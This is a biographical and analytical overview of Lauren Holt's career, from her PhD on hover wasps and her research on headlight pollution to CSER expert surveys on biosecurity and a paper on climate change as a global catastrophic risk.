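# Lauren Holt: research career at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

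## From insect societies to existential risk: training, posts and dates

Lauren Holt is a zoologist who moved from studying insect societies to studying global catastrophes. She holds a PhD in sociobiology, the study of how social behaviour in animals evolves, and became a research associate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Her work there covered chronic disease, climate change and ecological collapse. She also made art and wrote essays about the future of nature.

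Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Cambridge philosopher Huw Price set up CSER in 2012, according to the centre's *About us*. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, and the full-time team later grew to fourteen. They study biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Two of those areas concern living things, which partly explains why the centre would want a zoologist. CSER now belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in 2023.

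An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss includes futures where people survive but never recover, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, including extinction. If a pandemic killed several hundred million people and societies then recovered, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

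Usage is looser in practice. In the guide to a 2019 art exhibition, CSER used the narrow sense, threats to the existence of the species, and gave the example of the Toba eruption 70,000 years ago, which may have left between 3,000 and 10,000 people alive. Holt took a broader view in *Meet the Researcher*, a 2021 CSER interview. She distinguished risks that would wipe humanity out from risks that would change people so radically that they became something else. Between the two she placed futures in which humans survive and remain recognisably human but live very differently.

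Holt called her route into the field "fairly unusual". She studied zoology at University College London (UCL), with an emphasis on genetics and evolutionary biology, then did a PhD at the University of Sussex on Malaysian hover wasps and ground-dwelling sweat bees. She also did long-term fieldwork in places including Nigeria and Israel, and told CSER that living at remote field sites was a strength in thinking about how ecosystems collapse.

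### Why a wasp that can breed helps another to breed

The hover wasp *Liostenogaster flavolineata* lives in groups of one to ten females, all of which can mate and lay eggs, though most hardly do. In *High reproductive skew in tropical hover wasps*, Sumner, Casiraghi and colleagues used genetic markers to identify which females had laid the eggs on 13 nests. On 11 of them, a single dominant female had laid all the female eggs. The other females were helpers, although a young female can leave and found her own nest. Natural selection should weed out a habit that leaves an animal with fewer descendants, so it is puzzling that helpers stay. Holt said this element of choice fascinated her.

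The standard answer comes from the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, whose formula Open Magazine's *Wasps and the Golden Rule* dates to 1964. Relatives share genes, so an animal can pass its genes on by helping a relative to breed. University of Bristol's *Hamilton’s anomaly* puts the rule in words: selection favours a selfless act if the benefit to the related recipient outweighs the cost to the altruist. In symbols, helping spreads when

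*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of young the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra young the recipient raises, and *r* is the relatedness between the two, which discounts the benefit. Suppose a female could raise two young alone, and that her help would let another female raise five more than she otherwise would. With a relatedness of one half, the value for full siblings in humans, the helper's side of the ledger is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which beats 2, and she should stay. With a relatedness of one quarter it is 1.25, and she should go.

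If the two females are unrelated, *r* is zero, and no benefit to the recipient, however large, can make up for a loss to the helper. Yet unrelated paper wasps form nests together and help a dominant female lay eggs. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule only if the helper gains something for herself.

One possible benefit of staying, which does not depend on relatedness, is the chance to inherit the nest. Hover wasps queue by age for the egg-laying role. According to lecture slides from the University of Sussex, the youngest wasp's chance of inheriting is her expected lifespan divided by the sum of her own and those of all the wasps ahead of her. If all have the same life expectancy, that comes to 1/*n* in a group of *n*. A newcomer in a group of five would then have a one-in-five chance, and if the top position yielded fifteen young, waiting would yield three on average, compared with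 the two she could raise alone.

Another possible explanation is insurance. *Insurance-based advantage to helpers in a tropical hover wasp*, by Field, Shreeves and colleagues, starts from the fact that in many of these insects the young take longer to develop than an adult carer is likely to live. When a lone mother dies, her brood usually dies too, whereas in a group the surviving females can finish rearing it. Helpers may also give up very little, because they would have been poor breeders anyway. Researchers at the University of Sussex have tested that idea on sweat bees by experimentally altering the condition of helpers. Sweat bees suit such questions because at least one species, *Halictus rubicundus*, switches between solitary and social life as its environment changes (Alison Field, *How sociable southern bees adapt to a solitary life up North*, 2010).

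Holt's thesis also considered a purely statistical benefit of living in groups. The central limit theorem implies that an average over many samples varies less than an average over few. *Evolution of sociality by natural selection on variances in reproductive fitness* (2007) applies this to foraging: more wasps make more trips, so a larger group's food supply is more predictable. Suppose each wasp has an even chance of bringing home two prey items or none on a given day. A lone mother's larvae go hungry on half of all days on average, while four wasps that pool their catch all fail on only one day in sixteen. The average catch per wasp is one item in both cases, but the variance of that average falls in proportion to 1/*n* for a group of *n* wasps. If hungry days kill larvae or slow their development, the group raises more offspring from the same amount of food, whether or not its members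 are kin.

If the idea is right, a more erratic food supply should harm the brood. In *Genetic structure, reproductive skew, and the evolution of sociality*, Holt tested this in the field by manipulating how much the food supply to hover wasp nests varied. Greater variance had no effect on how many young the wasps aborted or how fast the larvae grew. Some of the theory's assumptions did hold, in that smaller groups produced more brood per female and also removed more of it. Holt suggested that small groups may well be affected by the irregular supply but work harder to make up for it. That would explain the result, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove, because a group that always compensates will look the same as one with nothing to compensate for.

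The rest of the thesis returned to kinship. Holt found no significant difference between new colonies, where relatedness is low, and mature ones in how nest-mates divided reproduction, although in theory relatedness should affect this. Group size made no difference either. Daughters and nieces of the dominant female were more likely to be in the lowest ranks of the queue, where foraging is hardest and a helper gains most through her relatives. This is consistent with Hamilton's theory about who should work, but a queue ordered by age would also tend to put the dominant female's daughters at the back, because they hatched after she became dominant.

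These problems lead on to multi-level selection, the idea that natural selection can act on groups as well as on genes and individuals. Holt described it as a question of which unit, or units, natural selection "sees". For example, one group of ten animals might have eight helpers and another group of ten might have two. Each animal would have five young without any helpers. Each helper adds one to the total of every animal in her group, including herself, but helping reduces her own total by two. In the first group, helpers have 11 young each and the others 13; in the second, helpers have 5 and the others 7. The helpers' share therefore falls within each group. Across both groups, however, helpers leave 98 young and the others 82, so the helpers' share of the population rises from 50 to about 54 per cent, because the group with more helpers produces more young.

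This only works if helpers cluster with other helpers. Because *r* measures that clustering, many biologists regard the two accounts as different ways of describing one process. Others think the difference is more substantial. Nowak and colleagues played down kinship in explaining eusociality, the condition in which some members of a society give up breeding to help others breed. According to the abstract of a published reply disputing this, indexed by the Australian research-data body ARDC, eusociality has only ever arisen in lineages where mothers lived with broods of full siblings. On this view, eusocial societies did not begin with unrelated helpers, though such helpers may sustain them.

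Holt told CSER that she thinks there are "a lot of universal principles of social organization", in insects and humans alike, and that multi-level selection helps her think about how human groups behave when they face shared risks. The analogy is suggestive, though the wasp data don't establish anything about people. A country or company can gain by behaviour that leaves everybody worse off, much as the non-helpers described above do.

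### Headlights and mongooses

After her PhD, Holt held jobs on light pollution and then on the social behaviour of banded mongooses. Both topics connect her to the University of Exeter, and the light-pollution papers give the first firm dates in her career. She and three Exeter colleagues wrote *Impacts of Artificial Light at Night on Biological Timings* (Gaston, Davies and colleagues, 2017), a review of how artificial light disturbs the timing of biological activity. She places this work after her doctorate, so the degree must predate it, although the Sussex repository gives only the date it posted the thesis, 9 June 2023.

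A second paper, *Nature, extent and ecological implications of night‐time light from road vehicles* (Gaston and Holt, 2018), contained new measurements of car headlights. Ecologists had studied streetlights at length but had almost ignored cars. Gaston and Holt held a spectrometer against the full-beam headlights of 35 cars of various makes and ages, using blackout fabric to keep out other light. Newer cars typically gave 2,000 to 8,000 lux at the lamp, but how far the beam carries matters more for wildlife. A family car that produced nearly 10,000 lux at the lamp still delivered 25 lux at 50 metres and more than 1 lux at 100 metres. By comparison, a streetlight gives 10 to 20 lux on the ground directly beneath it and usually less than 1 lux a few metres away, and a full moon gives about 0.1 lux.

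The two also put light recorders beside three roads in Cornwall for 18 hours on 19 December 2016, a cloudy night with light rain. They placed each recorder 55 centimetres above the ground and three metres from the middle of the oncoming lane. They concluded that headlights often expose roadside vegetation to around 300 lux, and occasionally to 1,000 lux or more, which is like daylight under heavy cloud. Many biological responses to light begin below 1 lux.

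The fieldwork was small, covering three sites on one night, and it measured light, not animals or plants. The case for ecological harm relies on thresholds found by other researchers, mostly with streetlights, and Gaston and Holt acknowledged that how the effects change as light gets stronger was poorly understood. Lux is also a unit based on human vision. Still, the measurements are nearly enough to support the central point that, outside towns, streetlights reach only a small proportion of Britain's 238,000 hectares of road verge, while headlights reach virtually all of it at some time. This line of work has been influential by the standards of Holt's output. Rankless' *Lauren Holt*, a profile that draws on the bibliographic database OpenAlex, lists seven papers and 320 citations, and shows that papers on light and the environment often cite her.

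In her University of Exeter staff profile, Holt described managing the lab side of a project on how banded mongooses trade off reproduction, growth and longevity. Banded mongooses share the raising of young, with females nursing one another's pups and adults escorting them. Her own topic was oxidative shielding, the possibility that an animal raises its antioxidant levels at critical moments such as mating or breeding. It was unclear whether a mother would be protecting herself or protecting her offspring from damaging by-products of her metabolism. By this time Holt was also running events that brought artists and scientists together. She later told CSER that she had felt ready for a change and that "CSER was seeking a biologist".

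### The Cambridge post

CSER's periodic reports, its web pages and a few outside mentions fix her time there at several points.

| Date | Mention | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Article by Holt, with the title research associate | BBC |
| 18–20 October 2019 | Presents at Effective Altruism Global London | CSER |
| 20–22 November 2019 | Takes part in a Hamburg conference on "Uncancelling the Future" | CSER |
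| 3–4 December 2019 | Presents at the annual conference of the Ministry of Defence's think-tank | CSER |
| 17 February 2021 | Interview, with the title research associate | CSER |
| February 2025 | Stored copy of her staff page, in the past tense | CSER |
| October 2025 | Online post, with the title research affiliate | CSER |

Holt's start date at CSER is less certain than her end date. CSER's spring 2019 report, which covers the five months from October 2018, lists two new postdoctoral research associates, Ellen Quigley and Jess Whittlestone, but not Holt, so she probably joined before or after that period. Her April 2018 headlights paper gives an Exeter address, but this is weak evidence that she joined after the period, because journals often print the address where an author did the work.

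Holt's early work at Cambridge was primarily on how chronic disease might interact with other catastrophes, according to an undated profile at CRASSH, the university's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities. By February 2021 CSER described this as her initial work and said she would spend the next two years on a project about ecological narratives, with a grant from the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation. If the grant ran to schedule, it ended in early 2023. CSER's staff page, as archived in February 2025, has nearly the same biography but says she "was part of" the bio-risk area and "held" the grant. Her time as a research associate therefore seems to have ended between February 2021 and February 2025, though CSER doesn't give the day or year.

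The latest dated mention of any role for Holt is from October 2025 and gives her title as affiliate. Affiliates and research associates hold different positions at CSER; Quigley, for example, was an affiliate before she became an associate. Holt's author page at the World Economic Forum still has the older title above a 2026 copyright line, but its text matches her early chronic-disease biography and is almost certainly out of date.

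## Biological risk: chronic disease and two expert surveys

Holt's first project at CSER was on chronic disease, meaning long-lasting illnesses such as diabetes or heart disease. It also covered infectious chronic diseases, a group that includes HIV. CSER called these diseases an understudied source of catastrophic risk. Public information about the project comes mainly from short profiles, so it is unclear what evidence she gathered or what she concluded.

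The idea is probably that long-term illness weakens a population and its health services before another shock arrives. Nobody expects diabetes to end civilisation by itself, but treating it uses capacity that an emergency would need. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospital beds and chronic illness fills 900 of them. If chronic illness rises by 5 per cent, it fills 945, and the number of free beds falls by nearly half, from 100 to 55.

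Disasters also make chronic illness worse. *Identifying and Describing the Impact of Cyclone, Storm and Flood Related Disasters* (2015) explains that these events can cut people off from treatment, equipment, clean water and food, so some die of conditions they would otherwise have lived with. Poorer countries often face chronic and infectious disease together, which *Chronic Disease Management in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2009) calls a "double burden". Clinics there mostly treat acute illness but must also find staff and money for patients who need lifelong care.

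This evidence supports the mechanism at the scale of a flood or a strained clinic, which is far smaller than a global catastrophe. Chronic diseases cause 71 per cent of deaths worldwide, according to *The Problems Experienced by Employees with Chronic Disease during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), yet societies have lived with a heavy burden of them for decades without collapsing. Much of that burden exists because people now live long enough to develop cancer or heart disease. To make the case for catastrophic risk, a researcher would have to show that chronic illness could make an otherwise survivable global disaster unsurvivable.

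The claim that the subject is understudied is easier to support. McLaughlin and Beck (2025), in *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, argue that research on global catastrophic risk concentrates on sudden, violent events, while a separate literature on planetary boundaries deals with slow and possibly irreversible change. They use pandemics and food insecurity to show how the two interact. Chronic disease is also slow, so it could easily fall outside a field focused mostly on sudden events.

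Covid-19 was an obvious example for the project. Holt told CSER in 2021 that it had shown how fragile human health and the systems that support it were against a natural virus that "could have been much deadlier". She expected deadlier viruses to jump between species more often as ecosystems broke down, and also worried about engineered ones. Both concerns appear in two large surveys of experts that she co-wrote, with her CSER colleague Luke Kemp as lead author.

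### From 450 questions to 80

The UK government's 2018 biological security strategy covered natural, accidental and deliberate risks to people, the economy and the environment, but didn't specify what research it needed. In *80 questions for UK biological security* (2021), Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues set out to identify that research.

A panel of six invited 59 experts in April 2019, and 41 agreed to take part. Most came from universities, government agencies and research institutes, but one came from business and one was a parliamentarian. The panel asked each participant for between 5 and 25 questions that research had not yet answered. Each question had to be answerable by a realistic study and have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements. Participants consulted another 168 people, 60 of whom supplied questions directly. After merging overlapping questions, the organisers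 had 450.

Participants then voted anonymously for the best tenth of the questions in each category they knew well enough to judge. Thirty-two people voted, but only eight voted in all six categories, and each category had about 17 voters on average. In July 2019, 35 participants met in Cambridge for a day. Working in small groups, they cut and reworded questions and sorted those that remained into 80 gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze. In the last session, the whole group replaced 11 of the gold questions with 11 others, so the final list also had 80.

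Several of the 80 questions are close to Holt's interests as a zoologist. These include how changes in land use affect the spread of disease, which parts of the UK's food system are most vulnerable, what risks imported soil brings, and what principles the UK should adopt for newly created species, including those made in attempts to bring back extinct ones. The question closest to her chronic disease project is how to detect epidemics that spread slowly, such as HIV, though she may not have proposed it.

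The workshop chose its questions months before the Covid-19 outbreak, but the list was published after it began. One question was about how to make quarantine work, and another was about how to model people's behaviour during an epidemic. But four questions were about influenza and none mentioned coronaviruses. A question about protecting people from unknown diseases was so general that it would have fitted almost any pandemic.

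One of the 80 questions was how to get good advice to farmers, especially when the risk of an epidemic is low. Researchers elsewhere have since studied a similar problem, though not necessarily because of the list. For *Socio-Psychological and External Factors Influencing Biosecurity Compliance in U.S. Poultry Farming* (2025), a team ran a booth at an industry exposition in Atlanta and collected 141 responses to a questionnaire about farmers' precautions against disease, some of which were later removed as unsuitable. Farmers who go to an exposition and stop at such a booth may well be more careful than average. *Evaluating biosecurity implementation in commercial broiler poultry production in Gujarat* (2026) used one questionnaire before farmers had training and another afterwards. The second covered their reasons for not adopting particular measures, which is closer to what the British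 experts wanted to know.

The government published a new *UK Biological Security Strategy* on 12 June 2023, according to *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, by Rose, Nelson and colleagues. It keeps the four aims of the 2018 version: to understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological risks. Rose and colleagues welcomed its promise of clearer leadership and accountability. That promise is a reasonable match for one of the 80 questions, about how well departments were coordinating, but this doesn't establish that the list influenced ministers.

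### Scanning for new biotechnology

The other survey was a horizon scan, in which experts propose, score and discuss emerging issues to find those that deserve early attention. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) looked for issues in the engineering of living systems that were new, plausible and likely to have a large impact. The scan updated *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), which had narrowed 70 issues to 20.

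This time 38 people from six continents took part. Each submitted two to five issues, and merging duplicates left 83. Participants then scored each issue out of 1,000 for overall suitability, without using the same score twice, and noted whether they had heard of it.

Some people score generously and others hardly vary their marks, so the organisers converted every score into a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

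where *x* is the score, *m* is the average of that person's scores, and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose two experts both average 500, but one has a standard deviation of 50 and the other 250. A 600 from the first gives a *z* of 2, while a 750 from the second gives only 1. The first expert's 600 therefore counts for more, because it is a stronger statement by that person's standards.

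The 41 issues with the highest average z-scores went forward. At least two participants, acting as "cynics", researched each issue in more depth before the workshop. Twenty-five people met in Cambridge on 9 October 2019 and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed an issue could not speak until at least three others had spoken. Everyone then scored it again anonymously, and the 20 highest-scoring issues made the final list.

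Kemp and colleagues did not rank the 20, because they thought small differences in score would give a false sense of precision. They grouped them by when they were likely to matter. Four of them show how closely the scan came to ecology and food:

- **Crops for changing climates (within five years).** Drought-tolerant genetically modified plants were already on the market, and others were in development. The experts wanted more scrutiny of how new traits would affect biodiversity.
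- **Agricultural gene drives (five to ten years).** A gene drive makes an organism pass a chosen gene to most of its offspring instead of about half, so the gene can spread through a wild population. It could suppress a pest, but one country or company could release it without anyone else's consent and might be unable to recall it. Companies might also prefer drives that keep pests vulnerable to the chemicals they sell.
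- **Microbiome engineering in agriculture (five to ten years).** Altering the communities of microbes in soil or in animals could reduce the need for antibiotics on farms. Doing so on a large scale could also create new vulnerabilities.
- **Live plant dispensers of chemical signals (more than ten years).** Researchers had engineered wheat to give off the alarm signal of aphids. It worked well in the laboratory but failed to reduce aphid numbers in the field. Even if it worked, the pests might simply move to a neighbour's crop.

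Holt also wrote about engineered nature in an essay of her own. The scan was more practical than the essay, and much of it was about regulation and money. One of its 20 issues was philanthropists' growing influence on research, and a philanthropic foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, helped pay for the scan.

### How far to trust the lists

Both lists depend on who took part. The 41 participants in the British survey included no specialist in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, although several had some experience of these areas. The horizon scan had a better geographical spread, but most participants still had a background in rich countries, and industry and policy-makers were under-represented. Its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia dropped out before the workshop, so the list of attendees included no African country.

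A more basic problem is that experts can agree and still be wrong. Both surveys used methods derived from the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's views and then answer again. Critics say that this gives unjustified confidence in judgements that are still personal. Kemp and colleagues acknowledged the criticism, but replied that structured methods improve group judgement and that expert opinion is useful where data are lacking. They also cited a long-running Delphi exercise that was accurate on 14 of 18 issues, which is encouraging, though it was a single exercise and covered only health care.

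Discussion changed the scores. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that deliberation shifted people's views. It may have, but 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop, so some of the change could come from a different set of voters. Any shift in views also did not necessarily make them more accurate.

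Unlike the British survey, the scan also had a safeguard against experts' tendency to overlook unlikely events with very large effects. The organisers secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative proposals reached the final list, compared with roughly 16 of the other 74. The organisers thought these "devil's advocates" had been useful. However, the speculative proposals were barely more novel than average, since a mean of 68 per cent of participants had already heard of them, compared with 70 per cent for all issues. Their success in the vote also doesn't show whether they were good forecasts.

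The best test of a horizon scan is to check later whether the issues it listed came into effect. In a letter published with *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the reviewers asked this about the 2017 scan. The authors replied that a full answer would need its own method and article, but they gave some examples. The 2017 scan had correctly identified adaptable "platform" technologies for responding to pandemics, but put them more than ten years away. By May 2020, developers were already using platforms built for influenza, SARS and Ebola to make candidate vaccines for Covid-19.

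A scan that gets a regulator to look at gene drives early is still useful even if its dates are wrong. Kemp and colleagues said that earlier scans in conservation had identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before they drew public attention. But a few successes are weak evidence that scanning works without a count of the issues that came to nothing. The British experts evidently recognised this, since one of their 80 questions is how successful horizon scanning has been for invasive species.

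*Horizon Scanning in Tissue Engineering Using Citation Network Analysis* (2023) repeats the complaint that most medical horizon scans rely on expert opinion and lack objectivity, and looks for new technologies in citation patterns instead. This would avoid having to choose which experts to invite, but it depends on existing publications, whereas experts can raise an issue before much has been published on it.

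People can also read too much into the list. CSER's collection of press coverage for the 80 questions includes the headline "Bioengineering threats rated as a top biosecurity risk", but the participants had ranked research questions, not threats, and only six of the final 80 were in the bioengineering category. The numbers from 1 to 80 follow the order of the categories, not importance.

Holt's part in the surveys is hard to separate from anyone else's. The scan's contribution statement credits her with investigation, drafting and editing, the same roles as 26 of her 35 co-authors. For Kemp, it adds conceiving the study, working on its methods and analysing the data. The British paper calls its co-authors the expert contributors, so Holt was presumably one of the 41 participants. Her place among its 39 authors doesn't show how much she contributed, because everyone between Kemp and the last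 author is listed alphabetically.

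## Vulnerable systems: the work with SJ Beard, Luke Kemp and others

In 2019 the BBC commissioned Holt and SJ Beard, a CSER colleague who previously published as Simon Beard, to write the article *What are the biggest threats to humanity?* They spent little time on asteroid strikes and super-volcanic eruptions, which are no more likely in one year than in another, and worried more about dangers that people may be increasing, such as climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and new technology.

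Beard and Holt briefly discussed artificial intelligence (AI), describing scenarios that ranged from autonomous algorithms that could crash a stock market by accident to cyber-weapons that could hold a whole nation's data to ransom. They also mentioned the risk that AI could help to start a nuclear war.

Beard and Holt's main proposal was to define global risks by their potential to disrupt global systems, rather than by the size of the initial disaster. Almost eight billion people depend on these systems, from the environment that provides food and water to the economy that turns these into goods. The eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 killed more than 70,000 people. The 2010 eruption of Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull killed nobody, yet it closed air traffic over Europe for six days. In 2017 WannaCry, a fairly unsophisticated piece of ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays),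 shut down parts of Britain's National Health Service.

Both cases show that a small cause can stop a large system. But aircraft were flying again within a week, and a global catastrophe would require disruption that lasts or spreads from one system to the next. A short news article had no room to explain how that could happen.

Beard and Holt returned to the problem with five others, including Luke Kemp, who led the two expert surveys. Their paper, *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, appeared in *Futures* in 2021. According to a note on authorship, the overall argument is primarily the work of Beard, the principal author, who takes sole responsibility for its defects. The paper is therefore a poor guide to Holt's own views.

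The seven started from a comparison with nuclear winter. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan set out how a nuclear war could cool the planet, causing a global catastrophe. Many people already feared nuclear war, but this gave them a mechanism to examine. Beard, Holt and colleagues thought research on climate catastrophe still lacked one. Some researchers had looked at heat that the human body cannot survive, which could become a serious problem in some regions after about 7°C of warming and for most of the world's population after 11°C. Others had estimated the odds of extreme warming, such as an 11 per cent chance of passing 6°C on a medium-to-high emissions path. Neither kind of research explained how a smaller rise might bring down a civilisation.

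They found three faults in the existing studies. Most reduced climate change to average global temperature. The studies also relied on models that work best close to present conditions, and they traced effects in one direction, from emissions to warming to damage, with little attention to how people would respond. A government might react to shortages by cooperating with its neighbours or by seizing their land, with very different results.

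### From planetary boundaries to failures of governance

The paper sets out a three-stage framework for organising evidence. The first stage extends the analysis beyond temperature to planetary boundaries. These are limits based on nine features of the earth system that stayed relatively stable during the Holocene, the period of about 12,000 years in which civilisation arose. In the 2015 version of the scheme, climate change was in a zone of increasing risk, and biosphere integrity (the survival of complex ecosystems with diverse forms of life) was already in the high-risk zone.

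Because crossing a boundary is not the same as harming people, Beard, Holt and colleagues also used an idea from Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh. The idea is that humanity has some resilience, or ability to adapt to changes around it, and that over a certain range of change, the failure of that resilience goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain. That range is hard to find, and Beard, Holt and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had applied the idea only informally.

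The second stage asks what could break and how the damage could travel. A critical system is a natural or human system whose normal working humanity needs to survive in its present form. Failures can spread from one to another by three routes:

- **Natural processes on a global scale**, such as changes in the atmosphere.
- **Networks that people have built**, such as those that distribute energy.
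- **Replication**, which covers both crop pests and ideologies.

This stage also separates the hazard, which could do the harm, from vulnerability, the weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure, the contact between the two. If a drought halves the harvest of a large grain exporter, the drought is the hazard. A country that buys most of its grain there is exposed, and it is vulnerable if it has no reserves and too little money to buy elsewhere. It can't stop the drought, but it can become less vulnerable by building up reserves, or less exposed by buying from several exporters. Earlier research on catastrophes had concentrated on hazards and so tended to miss these options.

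Governance comes third. Holt and her co-authors drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of a world with little global government, in which many actors each have a reason to do slight damage that is devastating in total. In a simple example with ten identical countries, cutting emissions costs a country 3 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten cut, each pays 3 and gains 10. But a country deciding alone pays 3 to gain 1, so none of the ten cuts its emissions.

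Beard, Holt and colleagues then argued that cutting emissions "is not a prisoner's dilemma", because it has other benefits at home. If cleaner air were worth another 2.5 to the country in the example, it would gain 3.5 for the 3 it spends and should cut emissions whatever the others do. They cited estimates that coal-fired power in the United States causes health costs worth 0.8 to 5.6 times the economic value it adds. At the low end of that range, coal's economic value still slightly exceeds its health costs, leaving climate damage aside, so the argument is strong but not conclusive.

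If it is right, countries would have good selfish reasons to act, and the obstacles would be mostly domestic. This fits the authors' other point about governance, that a few actors, such as fossil fuel companies, have strong incentives to do a great deal of harm. Slow risks make it easier for such interests to win, because each generation can ask whether it has to be the one to make the sacrifice.

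### The death spiral, link by link

To illustrate the framework, Holt and colleagues described a "global systems death spiral", in which collapsing ecological and social systems worsen each other. Their example links the biosphere, the food system and the political system, with climate change putting pressure on all three.

Climate change is already damaging the biosphere, and the evidence for this is the strongest in the chain. Holt and colleagues cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, which had high confidence that warming is harming ecosystems on land. Its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, which they also cited, found that climate change is restricting the range of nearly half of threatened mammal species. It is less clear how far this endangers people. One study they discussed concluded that biodiversity loss was unlikely to threaten civilisation,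 partly because species from elsewhere often replace those that disappear locally. Another suggested that ecological collapse could threaten several critical systems. Holt and colleagues said that neither was a rigorous assessment.

Damage to the biosphere in turn threatens food supplies. Farming needs fertile soil, pollinating insects and working cycles of water and nutrients, and losses of soil fertility and pollination are already affecting food security. Climate change also affects food directly through worse growing conditions, more pests, and extreme weather that disrupts harvests and transport. The IPCC had medium confidence that the risk of unstable food supplies would be very high at around 2°C of warming. This is good evidence of harm, but the evidence that any one of these effects could set off a worldwide failure to feed people adequately is much weaker, because it relies on what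 the authors called their "initial research".

The spiral can pass from food to politics, because hunger and high prices can worsen conflict and help states to fail. War games run for a 2015 risk assessment suggested that climate change would increase international conflict, but the results of statistical studies are more mixed. Extreme weather seems to affect violence more than slow climate trends do, and it affects small-scale violence more than wars between states. Beard, Holt and colleagues therefore treated climate change mainly as intensifying other causes of conflict. They also thought it might make a nuclear crisis harder to defuse. They cited a study that had counted 60 historical incidents that could have led to nuclear war, but they knew of no rigorous assessment of how climate change would affect the danger.

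The authors discussed inequality mainly in connection with this link. Climate change widens inequality, which they listed with scarcity and displacement among the drivers of conflict. They expected most victims of a climate catastrophe to be poorer people in marginalised communities, whereas the global systems at risk chiefly benefit the wealthy. They also rejected the assumption that migration by itself causes conflict, and blamed much of the harm on bad policy, inequality and racism.

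The last link in the loop runs from conflict and instability back to biodiversity loss. They are among its most significant drivers, because monitoring, law enforcement and property rights break down. The paper cites one study for this. A collapsing state would plausibly fail to protect its forests, but a global spiral would need this to happen in many countries at about the same time.

Even if every link is real, the spiral may not run away. Suppose each unit of damage to the biosphere leads, after a full trip through food and politics, to *g* further units. If *g* is below 1, the total damage from an initial shock of one unit is

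1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*).

With *g* at 0.2, the loop turns one unit of damage into 1.25, and with *g* at 0.9 it turns one into ten. In both cases the damage levels off, but if *g* reaches 1, it keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Beard, Holt and colleagues argued that the loop was potentially reinforcing, but they acknowledged that their work was a qualitative framework and not a complete risk assessment. They did not estimate *g*, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether the loop would produce a death spiral or a somewhat worse famine.

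### Objections from both sides

The authors also posted the accepted manuscript on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. CSER's *What is Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk?* (2021) linked to it. Several commenters on the forum thought the paper exaggerated the danger to food supplies.

One commenter wrote that yields of almost all crops had risen by 200 per cent since 1980, despite about 0.8°C of warming, and that studies projected a further rise of 25 to 150 per cent by 2050. The commenter put typical losses for major crops at up to 20 per cent, even with 5°C of warming. Yields of the staple cereals probably haven't tripled, as the 200 per cent figure implies, but the argument would still hold with a smaller increase. If yields rise by 25 per cent and warming then removes 20 per cent, they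 end up where they are today (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). If they rise by 150 per cent, they would still double after the same loss. A growing population would be in trouble only at the low end of the projections, and 5°C of warming would come long after 2050, if it came at all.

The same commenter also discussed the paper's other sources of stress on farming, writing that phosphate reserves would last 300 to 400 years at current rates of production. Soil erosion might reduce potential yields by 10 per cent by 2050, the commenter wrote, but yields were otherwise rising. Water shortages could be dealt with by desalination or by ending wasteful subsidies, since agriculture was only about 4 per cent of the world economy. Another reader, who had researched the subject for German policy-makers, expected the world as a whole to become better fed, but still expected famines in some places because of unequal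 access to food. This reader was also very worried about conflict and instability.

The commenter also objected to the paper's use of a 2004 estimate that climate change could leave 15 to 37 per cent of all species "committed to extinction" by mid-century, saying that other researchers had heavily criticised the figure. The commenter pointed instead to a synthesis of many studies in an IPBES report that the paper cited elsewhere. That synthesis put the share of species at risk of extinction from climate change at 5 per cent with 2°C of warming and 16 per cent with 4.3°C. Being at risk is also a weaker condition than being committed to extinction, so the estimates differ by more than the gap between their percentages.

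A co-author replied that the paper had acknowledged the growth in food production and was about sudden shocks. On this view, a catastrophe is the shock plus the way it cascades through connected systems, so researchers should ask how climate change affects critical systems, including by making people more vulnerable and exposed, rather than whether it is a catastrophe by itself.

Average yields can rise even as bad years get worse, and there is some evidence that this will happen. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the top four maize-producing regions in which the yearly chance of production losses above 10 per cent rose from 7 per cent with 2°C of warming to 86 per cent with 4°C. A loss of that size could raise prices around the world, but it would be far from a collapse of the food system.

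The reply gives no reason to count phosphorus as a serious constraint. The first commenter had asked for the probability of a global food catastrophe in the next 30 or 80 years, and the author promised to check with a colleague but later offered only a link to other research. The commenter also answered that some other event would have to do "99% of the work" in causing such a catastrophe. This is again the problem that the strength of the loop is not stated. Nobody replied about extinctions, but this matters less to the spiral because harvests depend more on soil and local pollinators than on the worldwide number of species.

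In a later online debate, a critic asked why disasters had not already set off such a spiral, given that the world of 1980 was poorer and less able to adapt. Someone defending the paper's approach answered that the highly globalised economy was recent, and that if the chance of a cascade was 5 per cent per century, we should expect a few decades without one. This is correct, but it also means that the historical record can do little to confirm the theory.

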